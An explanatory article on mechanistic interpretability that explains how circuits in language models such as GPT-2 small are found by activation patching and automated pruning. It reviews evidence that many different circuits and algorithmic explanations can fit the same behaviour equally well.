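# Non-uniqueness of circuits found by causal intervention in language models

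## What is a circuit, and how is one found in a language model?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers propose is responsible for a particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines a trained network's internal parts to work out which algorithms it runs. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit causally, by switching off or scrambling everything else in the model and checking whether the behaviour remains.

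Many different circuits in the same model can pass this check about equally well for the same behaviour. This casts doubt on any claim that one particular circuit is how the model produces the behaviour. Most of the evidence comes from toy networks, GPT-2 small (a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019) and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. All of these are far smaller than the models now in commercial use.

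### The model as a graph

These language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The list starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and two kinds of component add to it in each layer. Attention heads move information from one position to later ones, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple, small neural networks) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

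Because components only ever add to the stream, its content at any depth is a sum of everything upstream. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the i-th component as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the initial encoding. Every component therefore takes direct input from every earlier one, including components many layers back. This gives the graph that circuit research works with. The nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is the path by which one node's output reaches another node's input. A circuit is a subset of that graph.

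GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. Each head has three inputs, which are usually given their own edges. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws from, and the value determines what it copies. A head in layer n can draw on the initial encoding and the 13 components in each earlier layer, which makes 13(n − 1) + 1 sources. With three inputs per head, 12 heads per layer and 12 layers, there are 31,320 edges into heads. An MLP block has the same sources plus the 12 heads in its own layer, which adds 1,014 edges across the 12 blocks. The final output draws on the initial encoding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges.

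Researchers can choose a different level of detail. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, so the same small model has roughly 590,000 edges for a typical prompt.

### One prompt, three runs

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the field's standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 over such prompts and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

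Suppose a researcher suspects that one late attention head matters for this. Activation patching tests the suspicion in three runs, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call clean, corrupt and patch:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores the internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a near-copy with a different right answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the answer becomes "John". The researcher stores these activations too.
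3. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of the suspect head with its stored value from the corrupted run. Everything downstream then proceeds as normal.

If the logit difference drops sharply in the third run, the head was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching an edge sends the altered value to only one chosen downstream component, while all the others still receive the clean value.

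The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both versions above are in English and call for a name, so a component that handles either of those features has much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of the IOI sentence that reveal different components. For example, changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition, which reveals the components that detect a repeated name.

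Ablation means overwriting an activation to remove its information, and three kinds of replacement are common. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so the replacement still carried the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. Resample ablation uses the value from one other prompt, as in the patched run above. Unlike the other two, zero ablation also removes whatever stays constant across prompts, which later components may depend on. The choice of replacement can change a circuit's score substantially.

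A researcher can also run the experiment in reverse, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean value of one component to see whether "Mary" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising (corrupting a clean run) and denoising (restoring a corrupted one), and stress that they are not mirror images. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. If a component C works only when both A and B are intact, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If C works when either A or B is intact, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone has no effect. An experimenter who corrupts components one at a time can therefore miss both members of a redundant pair, and GPT-2 small does contain backup heads of this kind.

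### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit rather than a single head, researchers ablate everything outside it at once. In the version that Hanna and colleagues formalise, the model runs on the clean prompt, and each component's input is a sum over its incoming edges. Edges inside the circuit contribute the sender's output from the current run, while edges outside it contribute the sender's output from a run on the corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the model still shows the behaviour. Most circuits contain only a few per cent of the edges, so this test replaces the contributions of nearly all of them.

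Researchers measure how well the behaviour holds up in at least three ways. The first is logit difference recovered. Write D(M) for the full model's average logit difference and D(C) for the average when only circuit C is left intact. Then

logit difference recovered = 100 × D(C) / D(M)

A value of 100% means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure. A negative value means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, and a value above 100% means that it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Hanna and colleagues use a related formula, (m − b′) / (b − b′), in which m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. The two formulas can give different results for the same circuit. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, b′ is close to −b, so a circuit that favors neither "Mary"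 nor "John" gets 0 by the first formula and about 0.5 by the second.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output instead of two names. With p(y) for the full model's probability of token y and q(y) for the circuit's,

KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

summed over the vocabulary and averaged over prompts. Zero means identical predictions. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this measure. It counts any departure from the full model as an error, even one that improves the answer.

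Task accuracy, the coarsest of the three measures, is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports its results as task accuracy. A circuit that favored the right name by a logit difference of only 0.1 on every prompt would have 100% accuracy but recover about 3% of the full model's logit difference. Two circuits with perfect accuracy may therefore differ widely on another measure.

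### The 2022 IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working back from the logits and patching the paths into each group of heads they had already identified. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Three classes form the main mechanism. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that name mover heads give to "John". The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Of the other four classes, two provide a second way of detecting the repetition, one works against the right answer, and one consists of backups for the name movers.

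Mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of its original value, which is the circuit's well-known score. The MLP blocks were still running, so the score applies to a set of heads and not to a complete pathway from input to output.

Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the model's preference for the correct answer. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1. This smaller circuit was more faithful than the one they proposed, so they needed grounds other than faithfulness for preferring theirs.

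They offered two. The first is completeness, the demand that a circuit contain everything the model uses for the task. Take any subset K of the circuit and ablate it both in the circuit and in the full model; the two should still perform alike, so that

|D(C∖K) − D(M∖K)|

stays small for every K. Their illustration is a model with two identical, independent chains of components, either of which is enough for the task. One chain alone is perfectly faithful. But ablate that chain in both places, and the circuit is left with nothing while the full model carries on with the other chain.

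The number of subsets K grows exponentially, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences for their circuit and larger ones for the naive circuit. But a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with differences as high as 3.09, most of the original 3.56, and did similar damage to both circuits. Their circuit, the field's standard example, therefore fails the hardest version of their own test. Few later studies run the test at all, because it takes a lot of computation. Hanna and colleagues nevertheless expected that a circuit both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". Some later work also uses "complete" in a weaker sense. Chen and colleagues, for example, run everything outside the circuit on its own and check whether accuracy is near chance.

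The second ground is minimality, the demand that a circuit contain nothing it could do without. For each node v there should be some subset K of the circuit such that removing v on top of K makes a clear difference:

|D(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − D(C∖K)|

Every node in the IOI circuit passed the test, though for some nodes the difference was only about 1% of the full model's score. A circuit that passes is not necessarily the smallest one that works, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically don't claim it is.

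### Comparing circuits, and finding them automatically

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share half their edges have an IoU of only 0.33. Two random selections of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 31, for an IoU of 0.016. Hanna and colleagues found edge IoUs of 0.05 to 0.15 for many pairs of circuits for different tasks, and around 0.4 for close variants of one task.

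They also ran each circuit on the other tasks' prompts and found that moderate overlap was a poor predictor of how well one circuit would perform another's task. Their circuit for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58, by the same measure, with their circuit for matching capitals to countries. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Researchers still report node overlap and cross-task faithfulness together, as in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026).

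Tracing a circuit by hand takes a great deal of labour, and most recent circuits come from automated searches of three main kinds:

- Greedy pruning, the method of Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm, removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal that raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold.
- Gradient attribution estimates the effect of patching every edge at once, by multiplying the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the loss, which takes a handful of passes through the model instead of thousands.
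- Learned masks attach an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to each edge and train those numbers, with the model's own weights frozen, to preserve the behaviour while closing as many edges as possible.

DiscoGP, a mask-learning method, sets the closed edges to zero instead of filling them with values from another prompt. It therefore looks for a circuit that does the task with nothing else contributing, which Chen and colleagues call a sheaf. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that, despite their differences, these methods are typically used to produce a single subgraph per behaviour.

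### Starting from an algorithm instead

In a circuit search, researchers start with the network and interpret the circuit after they find it. They can also start with a proposed algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. This second approach is called causal abstraction, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists it and activation patching as separate intervention techniques.

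Suppose a network receives four letters and must answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. A natural hypothesis is that the network uses two variables. P is true if the first two letters are the same, Q is true if the last two are the same, and the answer is "yes" when P and Q have the same truth value. To test this hypothesis, a researcher first needs an alignment map, a rule specifying which of the network's activations stand for P and which for Q. In the simplest case the map is a list, such as "these three heads are P". It can also match a variable to a direction in the residual stream or to a function of many activations.

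The test is an interchange intervention, in which the researcher replaces a variable's value on one input with its value on another, in both the algorithm and the network. For example, on the base input A A B C, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "no". On the source input D E F F, P is false and Q is true, so the answer is again "no". When P's value from the source replaces its value in the base, both variables in the algorithm are false and the answer becomes "yes", which neither input gives by itself. To do the same in the network, the researcher records the activations assigned to P while the network processes D E F F, then writes them over the same activations while it processes A A B C. The proposal succeeds on this example if the network also answers "yes".

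The procedure is resample patching, with the algorithm adding a definite prediction for every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs and over each variable, on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In this example, a network that ignored the swaps entirely would still score about 50%, provided each variable is true half the time, because it would agree with the algorithm whenever a swap left the variable's value unchanged. A high IIA reflects both the algorithm and the alignment map, so the same algorithm may score higher or lower on the same network with another map.

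## How many explanations fit when every candidate can be checked?

GPT-2 small has so many edges that the number of possible circuits has 9,781 digits. A researcher who finds one faithful circuit there can't use brute force to count the others that would pass the same test. But in a network with a few dozen connections, a researcher can test every candidate. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained on elementary logic, and almost never found just one valid explanation.

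Circuit researchers rarely argue that a behaviour has only one circuit, but they often write as if it did. Méloux and colleagues collected examples, including one from Wang and colleagues' work on IOI, which refers to discovering "the circuit".

### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, determine a single value for it. Suppose a scale shows only the combined weight of two boxes. A reading of 7 kg fits boxes of 3 and 4 kg as well as boxes of 5 and 2 kg, and repeating the measurement won't show which pair is correct. The individual weights are therefore not identifiable from this kind of data, although their total is. Finding them requires a different measurement, such as weighing one box alone.

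Méloux and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations. For a given behaviour and set of tests, the explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate passes all the tests.

Two candidates that pass are a problem only if they conflict. An engineer can describe a program line by line or by its overall strategy, and both descriptions can be right. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only when they cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. The explanations may describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

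It can be hard to tell whether two explanations conflict or describe the same thing differently. A well-known case is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division. Bayat Makou and colleagues recount that small changes to the training settings seemed to produce networks with qualitatively different algorithms. But *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concludes that these networks all converge on the same algorithmic and geometric solution. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun (2026) proposes a general criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

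Researchers can start from the network or from an algorithm, and each route raises two questions about uniqueness:

- Does only one circuit reproduce the behaviour?
- Does a given circuit have only one interpretation as an algorithm?
- Does only one algorithm align with the network?
- Does a given algorithm align with the network in only one place?

### Two recipes for XOR

The main test case is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 (an OR gate) and that they are not both 1 (a NAND gate), then require both conditions. Another way is to check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", then accept either.

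| A | B | OR | NAND | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are different algorithms, and we can distinguish them by intervening. In the OR/NAND recipe, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical intermediate values, so swapping a value from one into the other never changes the answer. In the other recipe, a swap can change the answer. On the input (0,1), replacing the value of "B only" with its value from (1,0) makes both intermediate values 0, which flips the answer from 1 to 0.

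Both recipes can still score perfectly on a single network. In one such network, the first hidden layer has three neurons, which compute OR, NAND and a copy of A. In the second layer, one neuron fires when all three are 1, which happens only on the input (1,0), so it computes "A only". Another fires when OR and NAND are 1 and the copy of A is 0, so it computes "B only". The output neuron fires if either of them does.

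A researcher can test both recipes with interchange interventions, the swaps described in the previous section. If the researcher maps the first recipe onto the OR and NAND neurons, every swap gives the predicted answer, because the copy of A determines which second-layer neuron fires but not whether one fires. Every swap also gives the predicted answer if the researcher maps the second recipe onto the second layer, so the IIA is 100% for both.

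The network runs both recipes, one after the other, so they don't conflict. Each explanation passes every test, but each is wrong if taken as a complete account. A researcher who stopped at the first recipe would conclude that the network never distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0) on the way to its answer, when in fact the second layer does.

### The exhaustive search

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The nodes are individual neurons, not attention heads or MLP blocks. They have 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which connections to keep. The training inputs were 0s and 1s with a little random noise added.

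They enumerated the network's possible circuits and ran each as a standalone circuit, with every neuron and connection outside it deleted. 85 circuits made no errors on the XOR data.

They then tried to read each of the 85 as a set of logic gates. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, while a gate outputs 0 or 1, so the reading needs a cut-off above which an activation counts as 1. They searched layer by layer. For each neuron, they took the combinations of 0s and 1s that can arrive from the previous layer, examined the resulting activations, and tried every cut-off that separates them cleanly. Each cut-off turns the neuron into a particular gate. When several readings worked, they continued the search with each one.

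In Méloux and colleagues' listing for another network of the same size, one neuron can be read as either of two gates, depending on the cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. The activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, only the input (0,0) gives a 1, so the neuron is a NOR gate. With a cut-off of −0.003, every input except (1,1) gives a 1, so it is a NAND gate.

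The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, since the search did not cover gates spread over several neurons.

Starting from an algorithm, Méloux and colleagues took the two recipes above as candidates. For each recipe, they tried every way of assigning groups of neurons to its intermediate gates and measured the IIA of each assignment. They found 159 perfect mappings after filtering by set inclusion to avoid counting nested versions of a mapping separately. Both recipes had perfect mappings, and at least one had many, so the answer to all four questions was no.

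The figure of 159 is unusually high. In a later comparison of many networks, each had on average about 10 perfect mappings, spread over 2.7 algorithms. That is still more than one, but few enough for a researcher to examine by hand.

### Larger networks and different training

Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in wider networks than in narrow ones. They had considered that there might be fewer, because a small part of a wide network could do the whole job while the rest stayed inactive. They trained networks on a variety of gates and widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, which raises the number of connections from 10 to 40. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing valid. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one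 perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components.

Training networks on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once from the same two inputs. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, and didn't change significantly after that. A plausible reason is that a network computing more gates has less spare capacity for each one. Language models perform far more tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they are also far wider, which should increase it. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

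Changes to the training process made less difference:

- **Noise.** Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total went up, from 107,000 to 285,000. The number of perfect mappings barely moved.
- **Loss cutoff.** Perhaps the networks had many explanations because training stopped before they computed their gates precisely. Méloux and colleagues varied the error at which training stopped from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵ and below, slightly fewer algorithms aligned with the network, but the number of mappings per algorithm didn't change. Circuits and their interpretations were scarcer only at the loosest setting, 10⁻¹.
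- **Input frequencies.** When some of the four inputs appeared more often than others in training, the number of circuits rose. The number of perfect mappings showed no significant change.

Some untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate also had several explanations. So training can change the number of explanations, but it isn't needed to produce more than one.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, examines more systematically when equivalent circuits appear. It too uses small networks trained on Boolean tasks and finds significantly more equivalent circuits as the hidden layers grow. Methods that encourage sparsity helped only a little. For example, L1 regularization, which penalises the total size of the weights and so drives many of them to zero, correlated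 only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, with increasingly redundant circuits. This fits the multi-gate result and suggests that many circuits counted as different may be variations on a single route through the network.

Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, trained to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST images of handwritten digits. It had 784 pixel inputs, followed by layers of 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They couldn't enumerate circuits in the wide early layers, so they searched only from the first three-neuron layer to the output, using the values that the early layers produced as input. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Joining any of these to the complete early part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. This argument is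 sound, but the part they searched has only 21 connections. The result shows that a larger network can contain a small part with many valid circuits, but it is little evidence of how the number grows with size.

### How much of the count is real?

Some of the explanations in these totals differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit, but these use only six different sets of cut-offs. The four interpretations that share a set assign the same 0s and 1s to every neuron on every input. They differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of signals that no input produces. For example, in one interpretation the output neuron computes "not the first signal", and in another it computes "the second signal but not the first". These differ only when both signals are 0. An intervention could produce that combination, so the two interpretations aren't strictly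 equivalent, but the circuit-first search never intervenes on a neuron. These choices of gate multiply from neuron to neuron, and they probably account for a good part of the jump to 910,000.

The circuits also include near-duplicates. The search required perfect accuracy but not minimality, so a perfect circuit with one harmless connection added counted as a second perfect circuit.

The number of mappings also shrinks once duplicates are removed. For the same network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas for XOR that they could build from AND, OR and negation within three levels. Four aligned perfectly, with 12 mappings between them. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair use the same neurons and differ only in swapping 0 and 1 at the intermediate gates. For example, "not both, and at least one" becomes "not (both or neither)". Counting each pair once leaves two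 algorithms and six mappings, and one of the algorithms is the other with a redundant step added. This network therefore provides much stronger evidence for rival locations than for rival algorithms.

In the simpler algorithm, one first-layer neuron serves as NAND, and either of the other two, L and R, may serve as OR. If L is the OR gate, overwriting L on input (0,1) with its value from (0,0) should give the answer 0. If R is the OR gate, overwriting R on input (0,0) with its value from (0,1) should give the answer 1. Both mappings have perfect IIA, so the network does give these two answers. But L and R hold exactly the same values in both experiments, and the NAND gate should output 1 in both. The answers can differ only if the network uses the exact activation of the NAND neuron, which differs slightly between the two inputs, and both explanations leave this out.

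Logic gates may therefore be the wrong way to describe such networks. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) reports that roughly 80% of the neurons in MLPs trained to complete truth tables compute no Boolean gate. If that holds for the XOR networks, many of the 45,543 interpretations are loose approximations that pass only because the test is lenient. A stricter definition of a gate would then remove many of them, but it might also leave some networks with no valid interpretation.

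The tests were also lenient because XOR has only four inputs. A circuit passes if it gets four yes-or-no answers right, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. Interchange interventions add only 16 pairs of inputs for each variable. Even with far more varied inputs, the MNIST network had thousands of valid circuits, although its task was also a single yes-or-no question.

A further objection applies only to the circuit-first results. Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it, whereas researchers who study language models often use mean or resample ablation. Passing the deletion test shows that a circuit can do the task alone, but not that the intact network relies on it, and a different set of circuits might pass under another kind of ablation. The perfect mappings avoid this problem because interchange interventions insert only values that the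 network produced on some input.

Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a language model, but two faithful circuits with little in common would show that a behaviour's circuit isn't unique. Chen and colleagues report such circuits in pretrained models.

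## Does the order in which edges are removed change the circuit?

ACDC, a greedy pruning algorithm, can find different circuits for the same model and prompts if it visits the edges in a different order. It never restores an edge it has removed, and it tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals. An edge that is unnecessary early in the search may therefore be essential by the end.

### How ACDC decides

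Conmy and colleagues set out the algorithm in these steps:

1. Start with the full graph. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed into it. This is called reverse topological order.
2. Take the first node and pick one of the edges into it.
3. Ablate that edge, on top of all earlier removals, and measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the pruned graph.
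4. Subtract the divergence from just before this ablation. If the difference is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for the other edges into the node, then move to the next node, and continue back to the input.

With G for the full model and H for the graph so far, ACDC removes edge e if

KL(G‖H∖e) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The threshold limits the increase in divergence from each removal, not the total. The variants Conmy and colleagues tried with other measures also compare the score before and after a single removal. Small losses can therefore add up. If a thousand removals each raised the divergence by 0.9τ, all of them would be allowed, and the final circuit's divergence from the full model would be 900τ.

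A limit on the total divergence would prevent this, but it would make the order matter more. Suppose removing any of ten edges adds 1 to the divergence, whichever others are already gone. With a threshold of 2.5 on the increase from each removal, the algorithm removes all ten, whatever the order. With a limit of 2.5 on the total, it removes only the first two it tries, so there are 45 possible circuits, one for each pair. Under ACDC's rule, which limits the increase, the order matters only if removing one edge changes the effect of removing another.

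Reverse topological order determines when each node is visited, but not the order in which the edges into it are considered for removal. Conmy and colleagues leave that order open. Their implementation went from later layers to earlier ones, and they note that the choice "sometimes affects experimental results". For example, in a two-layer model, they got better results on induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence (after "A B … A", predict "B"), by visiting the heads of each layer in increasing order of their index. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so the model's computation gives no reason to prefer that order.

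The threshold controls the size of the circuit. In a small model that has 1,377 edges and completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, with a divergence of 0.33. A threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges, with a divergence of 1.2. The average logit difference between right and wrong variable names was 0.48 in the full model, 0.58 in the larger circuit and −1.7 in the smaller one.

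Conmy and colleagues also tried removing edges to match the full model's logit difference, and found that this made the results depend more on the order. On IOI the full model's difference is about 3.55, but in a single run of an early version the pruned graph's difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5. Suppose an edge contributes 1 to the difference. If the search reaches the edge when the graph's difference is 5.0, removing it brings the graph closer to the target, so the search removes it. If the difference is 3.0, removing the edge widens the gap from 0.55 to 1.55, so the search keeps it unless the threshold is very loose. KL divergence avoids this problem because it can't overshoot its target of zero.

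### Two small examples

The simplest case of order dependence is an OR gate, a node that is active if at least one of its two inputs is. Conmy and colleagues built one into a toy transformer with two attention heads, whose outputs x and y are each 1. The MLP block computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if either head is on and 0 if neither is. When ACDC ablates the first head's edge, the output stays at 1, so the edge goes. When it then ablates the second, the output drops to 0, so that edge stays. Visiting them in the opposite order leaves the opposite edge.

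Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but neither shows that the model has two routes. Each gate of this kind offers a choice of two edges, so n independent gates give 2ⁿ possible circuits, or 1,024 for ten gates. Two circuits chosen at random would agree on about half the gates, for an overlap of about 0.33 among these edges, and two circuits from exactly opposite removal orders would share none of them.

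In the second example, the divergence grows gradually instead of depending on an on/off gate. Suppose three interchangeable edges feed a node, and removing any r of them gives a divergence of r². The first removal then adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5. With a threshold of 2, ACDC removes the first edge it visits and keeps the other two, so there are three possible circuits. With a threshold of 4, it removes the first two edges it visits. The order stops mattering only if the threshold is so low that ACDC keeps all three edges or so high that it removes them all. A limit of 2 on the total divergence would give the same result as a threshold of 2. A limit of 6 would allow only two removals, whereas ACDC with a threshold of 6 would remove all three edges and leave a divergence of 9.

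Squared growth is a realistic assumption because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Three edges that each add the same amount to the logit of "Mary" would produce this pattern, even though none of them is a backup for another. Order dependence can therefore arise when edges simply contribute to the same logit, as well as when they are redundant.

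### Reordering the heads in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested how much the order matters in a pretrained model, GPT-2 small, by running ACDC repeatedly on IOI with a threshold of 0.00398. They used only prompts that the full model answers correctly. Every run went through the layers from last to first, and only the order of the heads within each layer changed. This still allows more than 10¹⁰⁴ orders.

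| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

The third and fourth columns cover all the runs together. Adding runs can only shrink the common set and enlarge the combined one, so the ratio of the two doesn't give the overlap of a typical pair. (The second row must cover at least four runs, since three circuits of 2,195 edges couldn't include 6,951 different edges.) Two circuits of average size that share the 174 common edges have an overlap of at least 0.33 under resample ablation. The corresponding minimum under zero ablation is 0.07.

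The order therefore changes much of the circuit, but not all of it. Under resample ablation, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run, whereas two random sets of 353 edges would share only about four. Under zero ablation, the common part was 14%, but those circuits were six times as large because the same threshold is less strict for zero ablation than for resample ablation.

Pairs of redundant edges can't explain all of this variation. Under resample ablation, an average circuit had 179 edges outside the common set. If each belonged to a redundant pair, the runs together could contain at most 358 edges outside the common set, but they contained 434. Some choices must have involved larger groups of interchangeable edges, or interactions like those in the three-edge example.

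The circuits' imperfect accuracy weakens this evidence. Chen and colleagues report that reordering the heads did not significantly harm the circuits' quality, but an average circuit got about one prompt in eleven wrong under resample ablation and one in eight under zero ablation. So the different circuits only approximate the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who reran ACDC on Pythia models, asked whether such circuits carry out the same computation despite having different edges.

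### Methods without a removal order

Edge attribution patching (EAP), the basic version of gradient attribution, has no removal order. It estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, ranks the edges by these estimates and keeps the top k. For a given set of prompts, it always returns the same circuit.

EAP does not depend on the order, but in the toy OR gate it keeps neither branch. The two inputs sum to 2, and a small change in either leaves the output at exactly 1, so the gradient is zero for both edges. ACDC finds one of the two branches, and the order of removal determines which one.

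EAP is also less stable once the prompts change. Chen and colleagues ran it on sets of IOI prompts that differed only in the names, such as Alice and Bob instead of John and Mary. It found different circuits, and their average overlap fell as k increased. This suggests that the circuits share their highest-ranked edges and differ further down the ranking, where many edges have similar scores. The EAP circuits also performed much worse on IOI than ACDC circuits of the same size, so the experiment is better evidence about EAP than about how many good circuits exist.

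Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method of Bhaskar and colleagues, adjusts all the edges together, so it has no removal order either. But it starts from random values and adds random noise during training, so different random seeds can lead to different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran it with two objectives: its original one (KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary) and a cross-entropy loss that concerns only the task.

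| Task | Objective | Lowest overlap of any pair | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average edges per circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task loss | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |
| Docstring | Task loss | 0.109 | 329 | 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.75% |
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.344 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.25% |

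With the task loss, two seeds could produce IOI circuits that shared almost no edges, whereas with KL divergence even the least similar pair shared about half. Chen and colleagues conclude that the apparent stability of Edge Pruning comes from its objective. A circuit that must reproduce the probability of every word in the vocabulary needs more edges, and fewer sets of edges can meet that requirement.

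This can also count in favor of KL divergence, since a stricter requirement leaves less freedom in choosing edges. But the extra edges in the KL-divergence circuits may have little to do with choosing the right name, and these circuits were less accurate on both tasks. The task-loss circuits are better evidence of non-uniqueness than the ACDC runs because they combine high accuracy with very low overlap. Chen and colleagues also searched for accurate circuits that overlap as little as possible.

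### Resampling the prompts

The experiment with names changed the prompts in one particular way. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the choice of prompts more generally, as a source of sampling error. Researchers looking for a task's circuit test only a sample of the possible prompts, and another sample might have given a different circuit.

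EAP-IG, the successor to EAP, averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted states. In the toy OR gate, the gradient is 1 when the inputs sum to less than 1 and 0 when they sum to more. Averaging over the path gives each branch a score of 0.5, so EAP-IG can find both branches.

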